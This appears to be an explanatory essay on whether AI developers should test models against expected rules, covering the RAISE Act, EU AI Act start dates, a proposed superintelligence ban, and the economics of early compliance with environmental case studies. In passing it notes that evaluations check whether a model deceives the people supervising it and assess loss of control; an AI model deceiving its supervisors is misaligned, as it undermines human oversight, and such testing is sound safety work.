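# Should AI developers evaluate systems against norms that do not yet exist?

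## What does it mean to test a system against a rule that does not yet exist?

Companies that build AI systems test them before release to find faults and to show that the systems comply with the law. AI law is new and changes from year to year, but a model may stay in use for several years, so a model that meets every rule at release can break a later one while still in use. Some firms therefore practise anticipatory compliance, which means changing a product or practice to meet a rule before it is binding. The expected rule may be a statute that has not yet taken effect, a formal proposal, or only a prediction. Carmakers, banks and arms manufacturers had to decide whether to comply early long before AI developers did.

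A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might draw up a test plan in December 2026 for a model that will go on sale early in 2027 and still be in use in late 2028. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the launch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives two later dates when the model will still be in use. On 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act starts to bind the makers of "high-risk" systems, including software for sorting job applications. On 2 August 2028, the same duties extend to AI safety components in products that EU safety law already covers. A customer that builds a hiring tool on the model will probably want evidence about the model's behaviour, which the developer can gather more easily now than after its engineers have moved on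 to other work. A bill before Congress might also outlaw the model altogether.

Start dates can also give companies a reason to launch early. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), if one unit of a high-risk system lawfully reaches the market before the start date, its maker can keep selling the same type and model without new certification until the design changes significantly. Lawyers call this grandfathering. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 and keeps its design would avoid duties that apply to a rival launching in January 2028. The exemption may be worth little, though, to a company whose tool is built on a model that changes every few months.

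### Evaluations, safety frameworks and compute thresholds

The developer's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might give a model hacking exercises or check whether it deceives the people supervising it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to have adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

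In a safety framework, a developer publicly states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one. Developers write their own commitments, but they can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking them.

Whether any of this applies to a company often depends on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies to a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for its safety duties on general-purpose models is a tenth of that, 10^25. These thresholds are convenient for lawmakers because a developer knows the size of a training run before evaluating the model, but they don't measure danger and are a poor guide to what the evaluation will find.

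### Four stages of an expected rule

The RAISE Act is enacted but not in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days for most of them. A developer can prepare for that duty by staging a mock incident and timing how long its staff take to report it. But some requirements are still to come, because the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules.

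A rule at the next stage back has only been formally proposed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. A developer can test a system against the bill's wording but has little reason to expect that exact wording to become law.

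Other rules are only predicted. Casar said in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress. No text of that bill exists. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the ban.

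Rules that people have only argued for are the furthest from being in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is researchers' proposal for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and its appendix contains draft treaty text. That text makes the treaty easier to test against than Casar's narrower ban, although the ban has a legislator behind it rather than researchers. An evaluation needs a precise rule, whether or not that rule is likely to be adopted.

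### How a rule gets from proposal to force

Federal agencies write much US regulation under powers granted by Congress. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the usual steps. The agency lists its plans in a twice-yearly public agenda, drafts a proposed rule, and publishes it for comment, generally for 30 to 60 days but sometimes for 180 or more. It must then justify its decision from the record of comments, data and expert opinion, and may not decide by counting comments for and against. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule. According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), White House staff review significant rules before the proposal and again before the final version, and each review generally ends within 90 days.

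An agency rule can stall at nearly every step. Comments may persuade the agency to drop the rule or propose it again, Congress can void the final version with a resolution that the president signs, and opponents can sue. Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024), in *Follow the Pipeline*, traced nearly 43,000 federal proposals since 1995. About two thirds became final rules, after 21 months on average. Agencies abandoned the others after 41 months on average, so a long wait is a sign that a proposal is less likely to become final.

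An EU regulation begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, bargain over the text, and both must adopt it. Regulation 2026/1744, the law that reset the AI Act's dates, shows the steps at unusual speed:

- 19 November 2025: the Commission issued its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).
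- 26 March 2026: Parliament adopted its amendments.
- 7 May 2026: negotiators reached a provisional deal, which Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says observers had expected in late April. A dispute over an annex listing regulated products had held it up.
- 16 June 2026: Parliament adopted the agreed text, as the record of the European Parliament (2026) shows.
- 27 July 2026: the regulation entered into force, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

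The negotiators were in a hurry because the duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have begun on 2 August. Those duties show how an EU rule can be delayed even after it becomes law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its provisions were to apply later, and makers of high-risk systems needed technical standards that would turn general requirements into criteria engineers could check. Both the standards and the national supervisory authorities were late, so the EU postponed the start date.

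States must agree to negotiate an arms treaty, agree on a text and then ratify it one by one, with no legislature to enact it for them. The treaty usually affects a manufacturer only through its own government's laws. Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are still at the first of these stages. On 23 October 2026 a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiations that would produce a draft treaty text by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Six days later 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a decision, and counting supporters is a poor way to forecast the outcome. In November the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according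 to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to US and Russian opposition. The parties settled for elaborating an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian account relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

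### Whether, when and how strict

A useful forecast of a rule has to cover whether the rule will come, when it will bind, and how strict it will be. A forecaster can get one right and the others wrong. Someone who correctly predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate high-risk AI would still have been sixteen months early if they expected the rules for hiring software to apply from August 2026, because the start date slipped to December 2027. The Commission had wanted to tie the new date to the readiness of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Commission's version, a developer planning for 2028 would also have had to predict how fast standards committees work.

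Stringency, or how much a rule demands, changed most in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The signed text applied to developers based on their spending on computation, but the amendments replaced that test with one of $500 million in revenue (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). They also lowered the penalties, to no more than $1 million per violation according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with expensive training runs and modest sales that prepared for the June text would have spent money on duties that the final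 law places mainly on much larger companies.

Even after a law is enacted, it can be uncertain whether it will apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in December 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Congress could also override state laws by passing its own, which US lawyers call federal preemption.

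Suppose a developer gives a rule a 70% chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 60% chance of binding before the model retires, and if it binds in time, a 50% chance of demanding at least as much as the test the developer has in mind. Multiplying these three answers (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) gives a 21% chance that the model will have to meet that standard. The figures are invented, but they show how a developer can believe that a rule is coming and still reasonably decline to build for one particular version of it.

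### What sets anticipatory compliance apart

Suppose that in autumn 2026 a developer adopts a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents everywhere it operates. If it does so to prepare for New York's law, that is anticipatory compliance. If it does so because it thinks fast reporting is good practice, it is exceeding California's current 15-day rule. An outsider could not tell the two apart until something happened to the New York law, such as a court striking it down. A developer that had been preparing for the law would then have no further reason to report so quickly.

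Following a voluntary standard differs in another way, because its text already exists and doesn't need to be forecast. The distinction is less clear when officials invite firms to adopt a coming law early. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the AI Pact, under which companies volunteer to meet key duties of the AI Act ahead of time. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice were in a similar position between August 2025, when the EU first expected them to follow it, and August 2026, when enforcement was due to begin.

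A developer can also test directly for harm, for example by measuring how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and the result matters regardless of the law. Such tests overlap heavily with tests for legal compliance, since both California and the EU Code call for developers to assess biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two kinds of test differ when a rule uses a proxy for the harm. Someone worried about automated AI research would want to know how much faster the research goes and whether people can still follow and stop it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the only test is whether a system has the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" such research. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can already automate research. On that reading, every frontier model fails, and an evaluation built on the bill's wording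 could not distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

### Legal rules and moral standards

A "norm" can be a legal rule or a moral standard, and a developer can anticipate either. The two overlapped when the EU's 2026 regulation added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer that tested its image generator for this in 2024 did not need to predict legislation, because such images already wronged the people in them. But the developer could not have worked out from moral judgement alone where the legal line would fall. The ban excludes cartoons, as well as realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. For systems not intended to make such images, the ban depends on whether the maker had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

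A forecast of a legal rule predicts what institutions will do, and it can be checked, because by a given date the rule either binds or does not. Moral standards are not enacted by a legislature and do not take effect on a set date. If a standard is sound, a developer has reason to meet it now, whatever people later think of it. If it is unsound, its future popularity may give the developer a commercial reason to prepare, but hardly a moral one. A developer could still treat an expected shift in opinion as evidence about what is right, reasoning that people will have thought about the matter for longer by then. That argument assumes that moral opinion tends to improve with time, which a forecast of a statute does not have to assume.

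## When does it pay a firm to act before a rule binds?

A firm that expects a rule can design a product to comply with it or change the finished product later. The later change, which engineers call a retrofit, usually costs more. In Britain, fitting low-carbon heating to an existing gas-heated semi-detached house costs about £9,000, roughly £6,500 more than putting it into a new one. The figures come from research for the official Committee on Climate Change, quoted in The Independent's *Government wasting billions by delaying net zero standards for homes*.

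Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, uses factory equipment to explain some of the reasons why adding a device later can cost more than installing it at construction. The owner may have to remove an old device, redesign the space around it and stop production during the work. But the difference in cost varies, and Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, claims only that installing pollution controls at construction is "frequently" cheaper. An AI developer can fairly easily add a filter to a finished model's outputs, but may have to retrain the model to remove hazardous material it has learned.

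The firm makes this saving only if the rule arrives and asks for what the firm built.

### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 if a firm builds it in now and 10 as a retrofit, in millions of dollars or any other unit. The firm gives the rule a 2/3 chance of arriving, about the share of US federal proposals that become final. Early work fits the final text half the time. If it does not fit, the firm still has to pay for the full retrofit. The firm has three choices:

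- **Wait.** The firm pays nothing unless the rule comes, so the expected cost is 2/3 × 10 = 6.67.
- **Build now.** The firm pays 2 for certain. There is also a one-in-three chance that the rule comes and the early work does not fit, so the expected cost is 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 5.33.
- **Prepare.** The firm spends 0.5 now on design changes that cut any later retrofit from 10 to 5. The expected cost is 0.5 + 2/3 × 5 = 3.83.

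Preparing is cheapest here because it is useful whatever the final text requires, though it leaves the firm without a safeguard for now. Designers of coal plants have faced a similar choice over carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. An MIT thesis, *Capture-ready power plants*, defines a plant as capture-ready if its owner could add the equipment later and still run the plant economically. *Capture-ready coal plants* (2007) reviews design choices that reduce the cost and energy loss of adding it later. An AI developer might keep intermediate versions of a model and records of its training data, which would help it answer questions regulators have not yet asked.

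The ranking changes with the firm's estimates. Each row below changes one number from the starting case.

| Case | Wait | Build now | Prepare | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.67 | 5.33 | 3.83 | Prepare |
| Chance of the rule is 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 2.17 | Prepare |
| Chance of the rule is 5% | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.75 | Wait |
| Early work fits 90% of the time | 6.67 | 2.67 | 3.83 | Build now |
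| Early work fits 20% of the time | 6.67 | 7.33 | 3.83 | Prepare |
| Building in costs 4 | 6.67 | 7.33 | 3.83 | Prepare |
| Building in costs 0.4 | 6.67 | 3.73 | 3.83 | Build now |

If *p* is the chance that the rule comes and *f* is the chance that early work fits it, building now beats waiting when 10 × *p* × *f* is more than 2, that is, when the rule has more than a 20% chance of arriving in the form the firm guessed. This threshold is the early cost divided by the retrofit cost. With the British heating figures, it would be about 28%.

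Preparing is better than waiting when *p* is above 10%. Building now is better than preparing only when *p* × (10*f* − 5) is more than 1.5. If the rule has a 2/3 chance of passing, early work would have to fit it more than 72.5% of the time. Even if the rule were certain, the fit would have to exceed 65%. At the starting fit of one half, building now is never the best choice, however likely the rule is. A firm at that starting fit gains more from learning what the text will require than from learning whether it will pass.

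The example understates the value of building now, because it assumes that a safeguard that doesn't meet the final rule saves nothing. If a safeguard that came close halved the cost of the retrofit, building now would cost 3.67 on average, slightly less than preparing. The example also overstates the cost of waiting, because a firm can withdraw a product rather than fix it. If the product had only 4 of profit left to earn when the rule arrived, the firm would withdraw it rather than pay 5 or 10 for a retrofit. Waiting would then cost 2.67 on average, preparing 3.17 and building now 3.33. A developer that plans to replace a model within months may be in this position.

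Average costs also don't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A firm that builds now and guesses wrong pays 12 in all, more than the 10 it would have paid by waiting. A firm that prepares never pays more than 5.5. A small company that could not survive a bill of 10 therefore has another reason to prepare.

### The value of waiting

So far the firm has had to launch on schedule, but often it can postpone the whole project until it knows more. Economists value that freedom using the real options approach, which treats an investment as an option, a right to buy something later at a set price.

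Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so the expected gain from building now is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is $386. The extra $86 comes from not building a factory that would lose money if the price fell. Waiting has this value only if the firm cannot recover its spending and can still invest later. The same reasoning applies when the uncertainty is about government policy.

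The extra return a firm should demand before committing can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a project whose cost *F* is fixed and whose value *V* changes unpredictably. In the simplest case, the firm should invest once *V* reaches *F* × *e*/(*e* − 1). Here *e* is the positive solution of *r* = ½*s*²*e*(*e* − 1) + *ae*, where *r* is the interest rate, *a* is the expected growth of *V*, and *s* measures the size of its yearly swings. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth and swings of about 14% a year, *e* is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

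Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should commit now if delay costs more than the chance that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Good news does not enter the calculation, because the firm would have gone ahead anyway. Uncertainty that is unlikely to clear up soon does not enter it either. By this test, a developer might sensibly hold a design for a month if a regulator were about to publish a key definition, but it would learn little by waiting a month to see whether governments will one day sign a treaty on superintelligence.

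In the worked example, a firm that postpones its launch until the rule's text is final can build the right safeguard for 2, and has to build it only if the rule comes. Postponing therefore costs 1.33 on average, plus whatever the firm loses through the delay, and it beats preparing if the delay costs less than 2.5. Few companies in a fast-moving market could hold back a product for a year for less than that, and Pindyck notes that the threat of a competitor entering the market may leave a firm no time to wait.

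The case for waiting is weaker when the launch date cannot move, because a firm that waits keeps its money but loses the low design-stage price. Preparing then resembles buying an option, since the firm pays 0.5 today for the right to retrofit at 5 rather than 10. If the rule has a 2/3 chance of taking effect, that right is worth up to 3.33.

Company accounts show signs of both preparation and delay. Chang and colleagues found that when more pending federal proposals were relevant to a company, its overheads rose and its capital investment fell. Overheads rose more when the proposals were likely to pass or officials classed them as significant, which is consistent with firms getting ready. Investment fell most when the proposals were unusual for the agency, perhaps because managers were waiting for news. These are correlations, however, and the higher overheads could reflect legal fees as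 easily as early compliance.

Uncertainty does not always cause delay. Farzin and Kort, in *Pollution Abatement Investment When Environmental Regulation Is Uncertain*, modelled a firm that expects a pollution tax to rise and can lower its tax bill by gradually adding cleaner equipment. Installing equipment quickly costs more than installing it slowly, so the firm starts before the tax rises, even if it does not know the date. A credible threat to bring the increase forward makes it invest more. Above a certain tax rate the effect reverses, because the firm cuts production and has less pollution to clean up.

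Farzin and Kort also report a result by Hartl about a firm that must own a certain amount of equipment by a deadline. If the firm knows the amount and the date, its spending climbs steadily until it reaches the target. If it knows neither, spending starts higher, falls and then rises again.

In Pindyck's example, the firm does not know whether it will want the factory at all. The firms in these pollution models know that cleaner equipment will be useful, but not how soon or how much they will need. An AI developer that is sure it will have to document its training data, but unsure when, is more like the firms in the pollution models, so it has reason to start early.

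### Grandfathering and the rush to launch

Lawmakers often exempt existing products because retrofits are expensive, and Shavell explains when that makes sense. Suppose a factory has a safety device that keeps the yearly risk of an accident at 7%, and an accident would do $700,000 of damage. A better device costs $20,000 and would lower the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent only $14,000 of expected damage, so the factory should keep the old one. If an accident would do $900,000 of damage, and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4%, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected damage and is worth doing. But if removing the old device and adapting the building would cost another $8,000, an exemption is the better policy. A new factory has no old device to remove, so it should meet the stricter standard.

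The argument covers only precautions that last. Shavell contrasts these with how often a firm inspects its tanks for leaks, which it can change at any time regardless of what it did before. Most of what an AI developer must do to report incidents quickly can also be changed at any time, although Shavell counts staff training and record-keeping systems as partly durable. Other legal scholars argue that grandfathering often does more harm than good. Shavell replies that they are right where firms must pay for all the harm they cause, but not where the law sets a standard of care.

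Firms that expect an exemption have a reason to launch early. Suppose the firm in the worked example could escape the rule completely by launching early, at a cost of 1. Preparing would cost 3.83, so the firm would rush, and it would pay up to 3.83 for the exemption. If there is an even chance that a redesign will end the exemption and trigger the full retrofit, rushing costs 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 × 10 = 4.33, and preparing is cheaper again.

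Buying or building early to fall under the old rule is called pre-buying. The economists Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, who found it among US truck buyers, suggest phasing in a standard or giving credit for early compliance, so that costs do not jump on a single day. Stavins gives an example from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which set a less demanding nitrogen oxide standard for early adopters.

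The exemption continues to affect decisions after the start date. Because new equipment is more expensive, owners keep the old equipment longer, which Stavins shows can increase pollution. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on US boilers exempt from the sulphur dioxide controls that applied to new boilers. The exemption made a boiler 60% less likely to retire in a given year and added about 1,150 hours to its annual operation. Shavell, too, criticises the exemption for old power plants, mainly because it lasted so long and let owners modify the plants substantially without losing it.

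### Harm to others and reputation

The worked example counts only the firm's own money. A safeguard that prevents accidents also protects other people from the day the firm installs it, even if the rule never comes. In the starting case, building now costs the firm 1.5 more than preparing, but it is better for society if the safeguard would spare other people more than 1.5 of expected harm in the meantime. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would include that benefit in its calculation.

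Reputation can also make up the difference of 1.5. Some customers will pay more for a product with a working safeguard, and a firm that knew of a danger and waited may lose their trust. But outsiders can see a safeguard more easily than they can see preparation, so a firm that cares about its image may build something visible that fits the eventual rule badly.

### Firms that can influence the rule

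The example also assumes that the firm's actions don't affect the chance of the rule. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, studied firms that hold back investment so that a regulator has to abandon its rule. A limit on pollution may be affordable only if firms have already bought cleaner equipment. If none of them has, enforcing the limit could close factories, and the regulator may prefer to drop it. Firms that foresee this have a reason not to buy the equipment. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

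Suppose an industry's failure to prepare would cut the chance of the rule from 2/3 to 1/3. Waiting would then cost each firm 3.33, compared with 3.83 for preparing if the chance stayed at 2/3. A small firm acting alone can't change the chance of the rule, so it would still do better to prepare. Holding back therefore suits a dominant company, or an industry whose members can rely on one another to do the same. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so each has more influence over what regulators think is feasible than one factory owner among thousands. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, but standards and supervisory authorities were also late, so the postponement is not clear evidence of hold-up.

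Gersbach and Glazer found that an emissions tax may not solve the problem but tradeable pollution permits can. A firm that has invested in cutting its emissions can sell its spare permits, which are worth most when its rivals have not invested. This gives each firm a reason to invest even if the others do not. In their model, all firms can end up investing even if nobody trades a permit and the permit price stays low.

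Firms can also lobby. In *Pollution Abatement Investment When Firms Lobby Against Environmental Regulation*, Farzin and Zhao (2003) modelled a firm that can spend money on cleaner equipment or on fighting an expected tax. The firm does best to lobby only once, on the date the tax is due to rise, if it wants a smaller increase, but it has to keep lobbying and spend more as time passes if it wants to delay the tax. Other firms may want a rule to pass, and Stavins notes that a company can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more.

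### Early compliance, delay or a rush

In theory, firms will comply early when a rule is likely, its text is nearly settled, and the work costs much less now than it will later. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline meets these conditions because it is already enacted and rehearsing for it costs little. When a rule is likely but its details are open, a firm should take steps now that make a retrofit cheaper, and build the full safeguard later.

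A firm is more likely to delay when it cannot recover its spending and expects important news soon, or when its product will be retired before a retrofit would pay for itself. Delay also makes sense when a rule is improbable, as may be true of the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. If a developer gave the bill less than a 10% chance, even preparation would not pay at the costs in the worked example. An industry that can make a regulator back down may delay even when a rule looks likely.

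A firm has reason to rush a product out before a rule takes effect only if the rule exempts existing products, the firm can bring the launch forward cheaply, and the design will stay the same long enough for the exemption to be worth having. A maker of hiring software that plans a significant redesign soon after the EU's rules take effect would soon lose the exemption, so it has more reason to build for the new rules from the start.

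## What did companies do when environmental rules were expected?

Environmental law is a good test of these predictions because governments usually announce such rules years ahead, so researchers can measure what firms do in the meantime. DuPont, a chemical company, gave up a profitable class of products before the law required it to. Truck operators rushed to buy trucks, and landowners to cut down trees, while the old rules still applied. Carmakers spent billions on electric models and later wrote off much of the money.

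### CFCs and the chemicals that replaced them

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap and non-toxic, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's by the mid-1970s. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the company's strategy over the next two decades, with help from DuPont officials.

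In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. It helped pay for studies and urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results.

DuPont's customers acted before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to end nonessential aerosol uses, when DuPont still had no substitute to sell. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept their aerosol sales while US manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market. The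 fall in demand left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

The threat of further rules then receded. DuPont noted in a 1986 position statement that world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new limits. In terms of the worked example, the chance of a rule had fallen, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but each was too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs while they remained legal.

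British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Researchers still disagreed about its cause in June 1986, when two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put the growth in CFC production into atmospheric models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production by the end of the century.

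DuPont had commercial reasons as well. By then it earned little from CFCs, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also harder to make, so it would face fewer competitors. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on government action. Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the director of the company's CFC division on the size of the opportunity once regulation removed 70% of a $3 billion market. A treaty also suited DuPont better than a US law, because it would bind European rivals and allow more time. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten.

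In March 1988 an international panel of scientists, including McFarland, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although the treaty required only a cut by half. Company executives said that they had followed the science and that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe counter that DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, and that its officials knew the panel's findings would bring tougher rules. Tougher rules did follow in 1990, when the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000.

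DuPont also helped make its own forecast come true. Once the industry conceded it could develop substitutes within five years, regulators and campaigners had a much stronger case for a complete phase-out. This is the opposite of the hold-up problem, in which firms refuse to invest so that a regulator has to back down.

The first substitutes for CFCs were soon regulated too. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, destroy much less ozone than CFCs but still contain chlorine. DuPont planned to use them to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. It argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited their use and scheduled a ban on the most widely used one, HCFC-22.

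Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company was making eight blends by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Maxwell and Briscoe reported in 1997 that some car executives worried about HFC-134a, the industry's choice for air conditioning. The Montreal Protocol had helped create the market for HFCs, but in 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended it to cut HFC production and use in stages because of the gases' effect on the climate.

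This does not make HFCs a mistake, because DuPont had sold them for 25 years by then and had used some of that time to prepare for the next rule. Contracting Business reported that DuPont and Honeywell developed a replacement for HFC-134a in response to EU rules on car air conditioning. In 2013, in slides published by the environmental policy institute EESI, DuPont supported a proposal to restrict HFCs. Its plan for HCFCs worked out worse because the new limits arrived while it was still building the market for them.

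A refrigerator designed to meet one new rule could conflict with another. In 1987 Congress passed a law requiring more efficient home appliances, and refrigerator makers expected to comply by using better CFC-based insulation. But the Montreal Protocol, signed the same year, threatened their supply of CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

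Electronics manufacturers had used a CFC to clean circuit boards. DuPont hoped to sell them a direct replacement, but they switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning. One firm's environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall," so the firm preferred to move at its own pace. A factory that no longer needed this kind of solvent would not be affected by later limits on HCFCs or HFCs.

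### Buying trucks before the standard changes

US emission standards for trucks generally exempt vehicles already on the road, which gives operators a reason to buy new trucks before a stricter standard takes effect. In 2001 the EPA finalised limits for model-year 2007 trucks that cut permitted soot emissions by 90% and nitrogen oxides by slightly more. The agency expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to a truck's price and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

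Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for pre-buying in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They began with a model of normal sales:

sales = constant + *a* × GDP + *b* × oil price + year effect + month effect + error

The error is the part of each month's sales that the economy, the oil price and the calendar do not explain. If operators were bringing purchases forward, the error should be positive just before a new standard and negative just after.

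In the seven months before July 2007, the start date used in the paper, operators bought about 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than the model predicted. In the seven months after, they bought about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer than predicted. Sales averaged about 14,400 a month over the whole period, so the increase was close to 30% of a normal month's sales. The increase and the decrease were not statistically different in size, which suggests that operators changed when they bought trucks rather than how many.

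The size of the surge is less certain than its existence. Oil prices rose 66% in 2007, and the model cannot fully separate their effect from the standard's. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins varied the period they examined from four months on each side to eight, their estimate of the monthly surge ranged from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks.

Pre-buying does not necessarily increase pollution. Extra trucks lower freight rates, and operators respond by scrapping their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. But pre-bought trucks pollute more than the compliant trucks operators would otherwise have bought, and they stay on the road for years. The net effect depends on how dirty each group is, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins conclude that theory alone cannot determine it. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared the EPA's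 assumptions for the 2007 rule, including those about sales and scrappage, with what had happened by 2022. The agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons, though pre-buying is only one possible contributor.

The evidence for early buying is weaker or more disputed for other standards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparably strong effect for the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards. They suggest that the 2007 standard stood out because it was the most expensive and required technology that many operators did not know and might not trust. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, studied the 2002 deadline, which the EPA had brought forward from 2004. They found that US and Canadian truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months beforehand. However, they measured production, while the later study measured sales. They also used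 different controls and did not test for a slump afterwards. Without evidence of a slump, it is harder to tell whether buyers purchased trucks early or the industry had a good half-year.

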